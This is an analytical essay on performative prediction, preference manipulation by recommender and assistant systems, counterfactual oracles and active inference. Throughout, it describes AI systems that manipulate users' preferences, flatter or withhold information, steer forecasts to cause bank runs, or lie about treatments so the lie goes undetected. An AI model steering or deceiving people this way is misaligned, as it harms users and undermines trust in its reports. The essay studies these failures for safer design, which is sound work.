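| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in her early preferences, and may still change her |
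| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the system | The system can't help her improve on that, and may still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often the system may do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | Quick forms of influence such as clickbait still pay |
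| Privileged reward | A set of preferences that the designer considers correct | She has to choose it, and the system may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often the system may do nothing |

The initial and natural-shifts objectives treat preferences as Farquhar and colleagues' fixed state and policy baseline treat other delicate things, but neither objective prevents influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that maximises reward by his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, although he then rates each further step at −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted, and does not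 help the system earn reward.

The final-reward row resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models flatter people or hide information from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that interacting with AI systems measurably changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, and that training on user feedback could make systems more persuasive. These findings don't show that any particular system shifts preferences because it was rewarded for doing so. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve the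 user's wishes.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and would rather limit it than eliminate it. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on, for example, how far it may shift her beliefs or preferences and how much conflict it may create between her immediate wants and her longer-term values. Another limit is whether she would endorse the whole course of events, judging by her final preferences.

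That last limit wouldn't be enough without the others. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that Alice asks to help her eat healthily, but that learns to soothe her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up happily eating fast food and endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start. The designer also has to choose a number for any limit on how far the assistant may shift her preferences.

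### Choosing what would have happened otherwise

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on the baseline you choose. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing as the baseline, and count any difference in how the person's preferences develop as influence. They concede that it can be hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice. They also point out that the numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a story in which the influence seems welcome, so you can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate.

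The choice of baseline can determine the answer. In Armstrong and colleagues' grid world, the default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct career is by definition whatever she would say. If the default were to walk to the father, the correct career would be doctor instead of banker when the parents disagree. Both versions are uninfluenceable, but the designer has chosen which parent's answer counts, as the child did in the riggable version.

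For some questions, there may be no undisturbed answer to use as a baseline. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often work out their preferences when someone asks, rather than recalling ones they already have. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive it than if they hear how many die, though the two descriptions are equivalent. Their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. An assistant that asks a patient which treatment she wants has to use some wording, and each wording may produce a different answer. Trying to work out what she would have preferred if nobody had asked doesn't help, because she may not have had a preference.

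Inaction is also the wrong baseline for some questions that do have definite answers. Suppose the softbot is due to compress old files before Friday, which will cut disk use from 90% to 60%. If it has to forecast what disk use would be if it did nothing, it will answer 90%, and the user may buy a disk she doesn't need. A better baseline would include the softbot's ordinary work but exclude anything it did to make the forecast come true, which means the designer has to list the ordinary work in advance. Even then, the user may act on the forecast. If the forecast is 98%, she may delete some files before Friday, and the forecast will be wrong even if the softbot never touched the disk.

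## Forecasts and reports that alter what they describe

When a user deletes files because of the softbot's forecast, the forecast has changed the disk. A designer can penalise the softbot for moving a file and still let it report where the file was, because moving and reporting are separate steps. When people act on a forecast, she can't separate reporting from changing the outcome, because the report causes the change.

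*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome they predict. Its example is a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The term comes from the study of language, where a performative utterance changes reality simply by being stated (*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, 2025). A forecast, unlike an utterance such as "You're fired", changes reality only if somebody acts on it.

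### Why an accurate forecaster steers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose the newspaper scores the AI by squared error, so that if the AI announces a probability f, it loses (1 − f)² if there is a run and f² if there isn't. If it announces 0.6 and the probability of a run is then 0.6, its expected loss is

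0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Now suppose that announcing 0.95 would frighten enough depositors to make the probability 0.95. The expected loss would be

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

Both forecasts are accurate, but the AI's penalty for the second is about a fifth as large. An AI that knows this and cares only about its score will announce 0.95 and cause the run.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected loss in a way that shows where the gain comes from. If p is the probability of the event once the forecast is out, the loss is

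(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The term (p − f)² measures the mismatch between forecast and fact, and p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster would face. Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability, but the proof assumes that the forecast has no effect on p. If the forecast does affect p, the forecaster can also lower its expected loss by pushing p towards 0 or 1. If announcing 0.05 would calm depositors enough to make the probability 0.05, the loss would again be 0.0475, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer a sound bank to a failed one.

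Oesterheld and colleagues use a more gradual response, in which announcing f makes the probability of a run

f − 1.5 (f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9).

An announcement is a "fixed point" if it produces exactly the probability announced, and this is the standard of honesty used. There are three fixed points in this case.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Mismatch, (p − f)² | Remaining uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Expected loss |
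|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The AI does best by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement isn't quite true, but the AI gains more from the added certainty than it loses from the error.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only honest forecast isn't the best-scoring one, and under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. They also generated 948 random ways a forecast over five outcomes might affect those outcomes, and found that the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.1.

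For questions with two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make this error arbitrarily small. The rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on it might forecast badly near 1/2 and well near 2/3. Under such a rule, the forecaster also always prefers either the highest or the lowest of the honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three outcomes.

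### Optimal models and stable models

Perdomo and colleagues study the same problem for models that learn from data. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point Z. The model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, D doesn't depend on θ. Here θ appears twice, so a designer can lower the risk either by fitting the data better or by choosing a model that produces data that are easier to fit. A model with the lowest performative risk is "performatively optimal". A model θ* is "performatively stable" if no other model would do better on the data that θ* has produced:

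θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*).

Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that heads has probability 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the probability by a quarter of a point. A forecast of 0.767 is stable because it makes the probability 0.767, and its expected squared error is 0.179. The optimal forecast is 0.9, which makes the probability only 0.8 but lowers the expected squared error to 0.17.

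A designer can find the stable forecast by retraining. If she starts with a forecast of 0.5, the coin comes up heads 70% of the time. She updates the forecast to 0.7, and the coin then comes up heads 75% of the time. The next forecasts are 0.75 and 0.7625, and they soon settle at about 0.767. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data don't respond too sharply to the model.

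To find the optimal model, a designer tests each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. To check whether the model in use is stable, she tests all the candidates on the data it has already produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight, while optimality involves a comparison with what would have happened under another model.

The difference between stability and optimality looks a lot like a difference in direction of fit. Under stability, the data are given and the model must match them, as Humberstone's believer takes the fact as given. Under optimality, a mismatch can be removed by changing either the model or the data. The optimal coin forecaster announces 0.9 partly because doing so raises the probability of heads, which is not a reason for the stable forecaster.

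### Stable forecasts that cause what they predict

The match with direction of fit is incomplete, though. A softbot that moves aips.tex to /papers and reports "/papers" has given the best report for the disk as it now is, so its report is stable. Similarly, a forecast of 0.9 for the bank run is stable, even if a run would have been unlikely without it. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a model is stable if the data it produces can't refute the claim that it is the best. A self-fulfilling forecast meets this condition because it produces the evidence that confirms it.

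Retraining doesn't protect the bank either. On Oesterheld and colleagues' curve, a model that starts at 0.59 drifts down to 0.1 as it retrains, while one that starts at 0.61 drifts up to 0.9. Neither model has any incentive to steer the outcome, but the designer's choice of starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge on the model with the highest performative risk.

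A designer who finds several stable models and keeps the one with the lowest loss is again steering the outcome, since she will choose 0.1 or 0.9 over 0.6 because they make the outcome more certain. She also cannot rely on confirming data from the people her model already reaches. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from a sample, such as an app's existing users, and then make predictions about a wider population. In the worst case, the sample's response makes the predictions come true, while the population's response makes them false. They also find a trade-off between changing the world by predicting and learning from it.

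Stability therefore captures one part of an information goal, that the answer should be adjusted to fit the fact, but not the requirement to leave the fact alone. Optimality isn't always a fault, either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict that a patient may develop a condition so that they can prevent it. They want the forecast to change the outcome, but they would not want a system to choose its forecast according to how predictable it makes the outcome.

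The difference matters less when the forecaster has little influence. If each additional point in the coin forecast added only a hundredth of a point to the probability of heads, the stable and optimal forecasts would be 0.702 and 0.704. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, and colleagues have since introduced the concept of performative power, the extent to which a firm can change people's behaviour through its choice of algorithm. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with the earlier paper, discusses the use of this concept in antitrust investigations. A platform whose recommendations reach most buyers can gain by steering them towards predictable purchases, whereas a small competitor has to predict what they would buy anyway.

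Dividing influence among many forecasters removes much of the incentive for any one of them to steer the outcome. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of a prediction market, traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has little weight, the price ends up close to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. The price can still cause a bank run, because depositors see it regardless of how many traders set it.

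### Beliefs that make themselves true

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what a rational person should believe if her belief affects the facts. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, answer it using direction of fit. They judge an action by what it causes, but a belief only by how well it matches the world. If God believes there is light when there is none, the belief is mistaken, even if it then causes light. The belief becomes accurate once there is light, but having caused the light doesn't count in its favor.

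They apply this to a puzzle by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten will come out with probability 1/2. If she manages to be certain that it isn't, all ten will come out. By giving up one obvious truth, she could be right about the ten other propositions, and her average squared error over all eleven would fall from about 0.23 to 0.09.

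Konek and Levinstein agree that changing her mind would make Emily more accurate, but think she would be irrational to hold the resulting beliefs. Once she held them, she would know that another set of beliefs, one that includes the child she can see, fits the world better. Her beliefs would not be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, argue that the bribe would not even make her more accurate. Emily's beliefs commit her to views on every combination of the eleven propositions, such as "the first child is here and the second is coming out", and when all of these are counted, the bribe makes her about twice as inaccurate. They concede that other bribes might still improve accuracy, for example one that only required her to halve her confidence in something she was unsure of.

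The bank run is a harder case for this approach because neither forecast involves denying anything obvious. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24 from forecasting 0.6 and 0.3625 from forecasting 0.95, so she has no reason to switch. But someone who already believes 0.95, in a world where that belief has made itself true, has no reason to switch either. Judging beliefs by their fit explains why the first person should not move to 0.95 for the sake of accuracy, but it doesn't settle which of the two forecasters a designer should build.

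### Paying only for the match

Boeken and colleagues propose to remove the reward for certainty by scoring only the mismatch term, (p − f)². In the bank example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would then all lose nothing, and the AI would gain nothing by choosing one over another. The newspaper doesn't know p, but it can estimate the mismatch from several outcomes under the same forecast. If a fraction p̂ of n similar cases turn out positive, the estimate is

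(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where the subtracted part corrects for chance variation in a small sample. The formula needs at least two cases, and a particular bank may have only one run. The AI also remains free to announce 0.9, though it has no reason to prefer it.

Sometimes there is no accurate forecast to reward. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 1/2 is then wrong. If cases always rise without distancing, any forecast of 1/2 or lower is wrong too. Boeken and colleagues propose asking instead for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of many cases under each response. In this example, the probability would be high without distancing and low with it. Both probabilities can be accurate whatever forecast the officials read, provided that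 the forecast affects the outcome only through their response.

Forecasters can still steer outcomes with conditional forecasts. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. Suppose these are treatments, and a doctor gives whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.25, because the doctor chooses the better treatment and its result is hard to predict. If the forecaster instead claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor gives the other one, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Because the doctor doesn't give the better treatment, the lie goes undiscovered and the patient's chance of recovery halves. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even when the conditional probabilities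 don't depend on the forecast.

The forecaster could instead be rewarded according to how much the patient benefits, which makes recommending the better treatment its best policy. But this replaces the information goal with an achievement goal, because any forecast that led to the right treatment would get the same reward, including one that wrongly claimed a 99% chance of success. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a reward for accuracy that is too small to make changing the doctor's choice worthwhile. To set its size, the designer has to know the smallest difference in value between the treatments.

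### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. A capable oracle could still use its answers to manipulate readers, even though its designer hopes this restriction makes it safe. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward.

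Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, S a proper scoring rule, and I a variable that is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

Only cases where the answer is erased count toward the score, and in those cases the answer can't affect F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

Suppose the probability of a run is 0.6 if the newspaper prints nothing. One forecast in a hundred is erased, and only erased forecasts are scored. In an erased case, the frightening headline never appears, so the probability stays at 0.6. Reporting 0.6 then has an expected loss of 0.24, and reporting 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.35² + 0.24 = 0.3625. Averaged over all cases, the losses are 0.0024 and 0.003625. The best report is now 0.6, and this holds for any erasure rate above zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with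 Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram in which the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the control incentive disappears.

Erasures also let the designer observe the default outcome, which path-specific objectives usually require her to estimate.

The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its normal value plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits perfectly in cases where its prediction was erased, but its published predictions stayed wrong. A company that would normally earn 6 got a prediction of 6 and then earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true. If someone asked the oracle how many readers would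 withdraw their savings after seeing its forecast, the best answer would always be none, because the answer describes a world in which nobody saw the forecast.

People who ask for a warning often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks hopes its predictions will be self-negating. For example, a forecast that a bank run is likely if nobody reads the forecast gives regulators time to prevent the run.

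Erasures have practical costs too:

- The oracle learns only from erased cases, so at one erasure in a hundred it gets one lesson for every hundred questions, and the user loses that answer. She can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then have to predict a world that the second might influence.
- The automatic system has to measure the result without human help and resist manipulation. To ask whether a medical treatment works, someone must actually test the treatment in the erased cases.

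*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning. The user still receives every answer, but the answers are only as good as the system's model of a world in which nobody reads them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle whose answers people always read, but which can only choose from a short list of safe answers. They warn against asking it questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. In that case the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

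### Whether the claim or the world was selected

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a map is about its territory because someone or something optimised the map to fit the territory. The match between them can't explain this by itself, because each carries the same information about the other. On this view, a claim describes the world if the claim, and not the world, was selected to produce the match. The account is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories to which Millikan's belongs.

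He acknowledges that this may be complicated, because changing either the map or the territory can improve the fit. The newspaper's AI is an example. It only selects an announcement and does not act on the bank directly, so on a literal reading even the steering forecast passes Demski's test. But each announcement leads to a different probability of a run, so in selecting an announcement the AI also selects a world.

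Calculating how much of the improvement comes from each side doesn't settle which side was selected, because the split depends on an arbitrary choice of which change to count first. Moving from 0.6 to 0.95 lowers the expected loss by 0.1925. If the announcement changes before the probability, the new announcement raises the loss by 0.1225 and the change in the bank then lowers it by 0.315. If the probability changes first, the change in the bank lowers the loss by 0.07 and the new announcement lowers it by another 0.1225.

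It is more useful to look at how the forecaster compared the candidate forecasts. If it compares 0.6 with 0.95 while holding the probability of a run fixed, it is choosing only a claim, but if it lets that probability vary with the announcement, it is choosing a bank run along with the claim. Read this way, Demski's proposal compares candidates as the test for stability does, but the criterion is how the forecast was reached instead of its final accuracy. Two newspapers could both print 0.9, one because retraining led to that number and the other because its AI worked out that panic is easy to predict. Both may have caused a run, but only the second has inverted the direction of fit.

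That history can contain several rounds of selection. Suppose ten newspapers each retrain a model on past data, and their models settle at different stable forecasts. If an owner then keeps only the models with the best records, those will tend to be the ones whose forecasts made events predictable. Retraining selected each forecast to match the data, but the owner selected models partly for their effect on the data. Demski's account leaves open which round decides what the forecast is about.

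Under this proposal, a counterfactual oracle's report of "0.6" is a claim about what happens if nobody reads it, because training selects the oracle's reports to match outcomes in that case. If the report is printed on a front page, a depositor who takes it as a claim about the bank's prospects now that everyone has read it has misunderstood it.

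## When one quantity serves as both belief and desire

Demski's test is harder to apply to some theories of the brain and some machine learning methods, in which perception and action both reduce the same mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it senses. The agent can revise its prediction or change the world until the prediction comes true. We therefore need something other than the mismatch to distinguish finding out a fact from bringing it about.

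### A handshake with one parameter

One robot, reportedly built to shake hands, starts with an expectation of how a handshake goes and updates that expectation when it takes someone's hand. A single parameter sets how far it updates, from hardly at all, which makes its handshake firm and forceful, to completely, which makes it passive and weak.

Suppose the robot expects the hands to move up and down by 10 centimetres, but the other person moves hers by only 2. Let m be the expectation, s the movement the robot senses, and k the parameter, which lies between 0 and 1. The revised expectation is

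m + k(s − m),

and the arm then pushes until the movement matches it. If k is 1, the robot revises its expectation to 2 and follows the person's hand. If k is 0, it keeps the expectation of 10 and, if it is strong enough, drags her hand through the full distance. If k is 0.25, it settles on 8, so it closes a quarter of the gap by revising its expectation and the rest by moving her. Expectation and movement match at the end in all three cases. The match doesn't show which side gave way, but the parameter does.

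Active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, follows the same pattern. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of someone reaching for a mug. Her hand is by her side, but her brain predicts that it is holding the mug. This conflicts with the input from her senses, which produces a prediction error. Her brain could revise the prediction to fit the input, which is called perceptual inference. Or it could keep the prediction and let reflexes move her arm until the input matches it, which is called active inference.

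A weight called precision determines which of these happens. In the simplest version, if the senses have precision π_s and the prediction has precision π_m, the robot's parameter is

k = π_s / (π_s + π_m).

A prediction with three times the precision of the senses gives k = 0.25. Her arm can move only if the brain turns down the signals indicating that the arm is still by her side. Otherwise those signals would correct the prediction before the reflexes could fulfil it.

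Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, traces the theory to the free-energy principle, according to which living things survive by avoiding states that are surprising for their kind. Surprise is usually too hard to compute, so the brain minimises variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. The agents that learned to play Tetris by avoiding surprise rest on a similar idea. A body that predicts a temperature of 37 degrees and senses 36 shivers instead of coming to expect 36. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, use the term "first priors" for predictions that take priority over others in this way.

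Agents that plan ahead need more than reflexes, and in planning models the agent's preferences enter as prior beliefs about how things will turn out. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* gives a common recipe, in which the probability of each final state rises with the exponential of its reward. Suppose a softbot gets 2 points if aips.tex ends up in /papers and none if it ends up in one of the other three directories. In the basic form of the recipe, its prior "belief" that the file will end up in /papers is

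e² / (e² + 3) ≈ 0.71.

Nobody looked at the disk to get this number, and it would be the same wherever the file was. Parr and colleagues call this an "optimism bias", as quoted in a review of their textbook, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

### Whether a prediction can be a desire

Yon and colleagues quote three of the theory's main proponents as holding that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat expects not to be hungry later, so it expects to press a lever, and that expectation makes it press.

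Yon and colleagues accept that one prediction can serve as a belief or as a desire, but they object that it can't serve as both at once, because precision is zero-sum. Any weight given to the prediction comes off the evidence that could correct it. A prediction strong enough to move the arm is therefore too strong to track where the arm is. Yet when something disturbs a reaching movement halfway, people see the error and adjust. The handshake robot also has trouble using one number as both belief and desire. At k = 0.25 that number is 8 centimetres, which is neither how far the person was moving her hand nor how far the robot first expected it to move.

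They also point to conditions in which people's desires don't match their predictions. People with drug addictions can expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. If desire is only a strong prediction, it is hard to say what these people are predicting. Krupnik reports the philosopher Colin Klein's further objection that even a very confident prediction doesn't explain why an agent would act to make it true instead of correcting it when it fails.

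Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer replied in 2022 that active inference already contains desires under another name. As Krupnik summarises the argument, the theory includes the states an agent prefers, and the agent is more likely to take an action the more confident it is that the action will lead to one of them. These preferred states are the agent's desires, and a precision parameter sets their strength. Smith and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated agent.

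The reply works for agents that plan. Such an agent has one set of numbers for how things probably are, which it revises as it makes observations, and another for how it prefers things to be, which observations don't change. The two sets have different directions of fit even if both are called "beliefs". Yon and colleagues had already noted that some versions of the theory separate predictions about the world from predictions about what the agent might do. They would welcome a belief-desire distinction there, though they think it would make the theory less unified than promised. The reply works less well for the reaching arm, where a single prediction both describes the limb and moves it.

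Planning agents of this kind score each plan by its "expected free energy", which Krupnik divides into two parts. Epistemic value rewards observations that reduce uncertainty, and pragmatic value rewards outcomes the agent prefers. Listing a directory gives the softbot information about where aips.tex was, and moving the file silently gives it none, so a designer who relies on epistemic value gets a search. If she instead writes the request as a preference for seeing aips.tex in a listing, the softbot can get that observation in two commands, by moving the file to /papers and then listing /papers. The theory can represent both kinds of goal, but the designer still has to express the user's question as epistemic value.

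### One target for perceiving and acting

Friston is also among the co-authors of a more general scheme. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, describe an agent and its surroundings with two probability distributions. The actual distribution p gives the probabilities with which things really happen. The target distribution τ gives the probabilities with which the agent would have them happen, and it also serves as the agent's model of the world. Write x for everything the agent senses and z for everything else in the system, such as its internal representations and its actions. The agent minimises

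KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)],

the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/τ) over what actually happens. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose the target assigns probability 9/10 to finding aips.tex in /papers, while the actual probability is 1/4. The divergence is then 1.72 bits. The agent could remove it by revising the target to 1/4, if the target has learnable parts, or by moving the file there often enough to raise the actual probability to 9/10, and the formula doesn't favour either method.

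The direction of fit depends on which variables a process changes. Perception holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the representations, while action holds the representations fixed and adjusts the inputs. Past inputs have already happened, so the agent can only fit its representations to them. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that the desired distribution becomes relevant only for future inputs, because actions can change those.

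Hafner and colleagues show why an agent that can affect events shouldn't treat the future as it treats the past. A forecaster who can't affect events may assume that future inputs will follow her model, which makes the divergence on those inputs zero, so she can ignore them. An agent that can affect events mustn't assume this, because if the future already matches the target, there is no reason to act. So whether a system is a forecaster or a controller depends on whether its designer counts future inputs as things the system can change. The newspaper's AI was built as a forecaster, but it could affect the outcome because depositors might react to its forecast by starting a bank run.

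Divergence minimisation also differs from active inference in that it makes the agent match the whole target distribution rather than seek the most probable input. If the target gives a probability of 9/10 to the file being in /papers, an active inference agent would always put it there, while a divergence-minimising agent would do so nine times in ten. Hafner and colleagues report no experiments. They aim to show that many existing training objectives are special cases of one formula, and they acknowledge that the formula can describe any settled system if one takes what the system does as its target.

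### A gamble that inference gets wrong

Merging belief and desire can also produce bad decisions. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains a family of methods that turn choosing an action into ordinary inference. Each step either counts as optimal or doesn't, and the probability that it does is the exponential of its reward r:

P(optimal | state, action) = exp(r).

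A probability can't exceed 1, so if some rewards are positive, one first subtracts a constant from all of them, which doesn't change how the actions compare. The agent then supposes that its behaviour was optimal and infers what it must have done. If each action has only one possible result, the inference works well, and the most probable course of action is the one with the highest reward.

Results that depend on chance are another matter. Suppose a safe act has reward ln 2, about 0.69. A gamble has reward ln 1000, about 6.91, with probability 0.01, and otherwise 0. Its average reward is 0.069, a tenth of what the safe act gives. But inferring the act from success gives the gamble a weight of

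0.01 × 1000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99,

against 2 for the safe act. If the agent started out equally likely to choose either, it now takes the gamble 85% of the time. Levine describes the resulting agents as optimistic and prone to seek risk.

The agent's error is in what it infers along with the act. It assumes success, and the best explanation of success after a gamble is that the gamble was won. Given success, the probability of a win is 10/10.99, or 91%, although the true probability is still 1%. The agent has changed its belief about the odds to meet an achievement goal. The softbot that moves aips.tex makes the opposite error, changing a fact to meet an information goal.

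Levine's remedy is variational inference, in which the agent looks for the closest match to the "success" distribution among a restricted set of distributions. If the set contains only distributions with the true odds, the agent can vary how often it chooses each act but not how often the gamble pays. It then minimises

Σ π(a) [ln π(a) − E(r | a)],

where π(a) is the probability of choosing act a and E(r | a) is its average reward under the true odds. The solution gives each act a weight of exp(E(r | a)). The gamble's weight falls to exp(0.069) = 1.07, and the safe act keeps its weight of 2.

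| | Agent may vary the odds | Agent must keep the true odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a win used in planning | 91% | 1% |
| Weight of the gamble | 10.99 | 1.07 |
| Weight of the safe act | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of choosing the gamble | 85% | 35% |

The agent still gambles about a third of the time, because these methods spread its choices across the acts instead of always picking the best one. An agent that picked the act with the greater weight would now take the safe one. Hafner and colleagues get the same result by including the world's dynamics, the rules for how actions lead to outcomes, in both the actual and the target distributions. The dynamics then cancel out, leaving the average reward and a term for how far the agent's choices differ from its habits.

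Both columns of the table use the same rewards, odds and measure of mismatch. They differ only in what the agent may vary, so the remedy is a rule like the one Humberstone's account suggested for the softbot with an information goal. Here the agent has an achievement goal, so it may vary its acts but must take the workings of the world as given. Without such a rule, an optimizer changes whatever reduces the mismatch most easily, which for the gambler is its estimate of its own luck.

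The rule can explore too little when the agent doesn't know the odds. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example that works with, say, 100 actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and 98 others always give slightly less. The remaining action gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. With many rounds ahead, the agent should try this action early, because one try reveals which reward it gives. But its average reward is 0, so its weight is 1, against about 2.7 for each of the other 99. The agent therefore has only about a 1 in 270 chance of trying it in each round.

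The method's weights look like probabilities that each action is best, and writers often describe them that way. But the unknown action has a one-half probability of being best, while its weight implies 0.4%. O'Donoghue and colleagues call this a fundamental failure and propose a modified method that accounts for the agent's uncertainty. So the agent must be able to revise its estimate of the odds in response to evidence, and to value getting that evidence, but it must not revise the estimate in response to the reward.

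### What preferences leave open

Rules about what may vary are easiest for a designer to apply while writing the objective. Someone studying a finished system has to infer its beliefs and desires from its behaviour, and several results suggest that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which part is belief and which is desire.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its central theorem. In this theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent's ranking meets certain conditions, at least one combination of probabilities and desirabilities would produce it, and usually more than one would.

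Take two users who are thinking about how full the disk will be on Friday.

| News about the disk | First user's probability | First user's desirability | Second user's probability | Second user's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of room | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Just enough room | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

The first user thinks a full disk is twice as likely as the second does but minds it half as much, yet they rank every possible piece of news in the same order. For example, the news that the disk won't be full is worth 0.33 to the first user and 0.29 to the second, and both rank it between "plenty of room" and "just enough room". The rankings match because probability times desirability is the same for both users in every row, and a ranking doesn't determine how to divide that product into probability and desirability.

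In general, if P and D account for a ranking and D is zero for what the agent already takes to be certain, then so do

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cD(X)) and D′(X) = D(X) / (1 + cD(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + cD(X) positive. In the table, c is 1/2. Only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit must c be zero, which makes the probabilities unique.

Other theories determine the probabilities, but they use more than a ranking of news. Leonard Savage's theory lets the agent choose among a very wide range of bets, and assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent however things turn out. James Joyce adds judgements about which of two things is more likely. An observer who can't offer arbitrary bets, and can't ask for such judgements or trust the answers, can work out only the product of probability and value.

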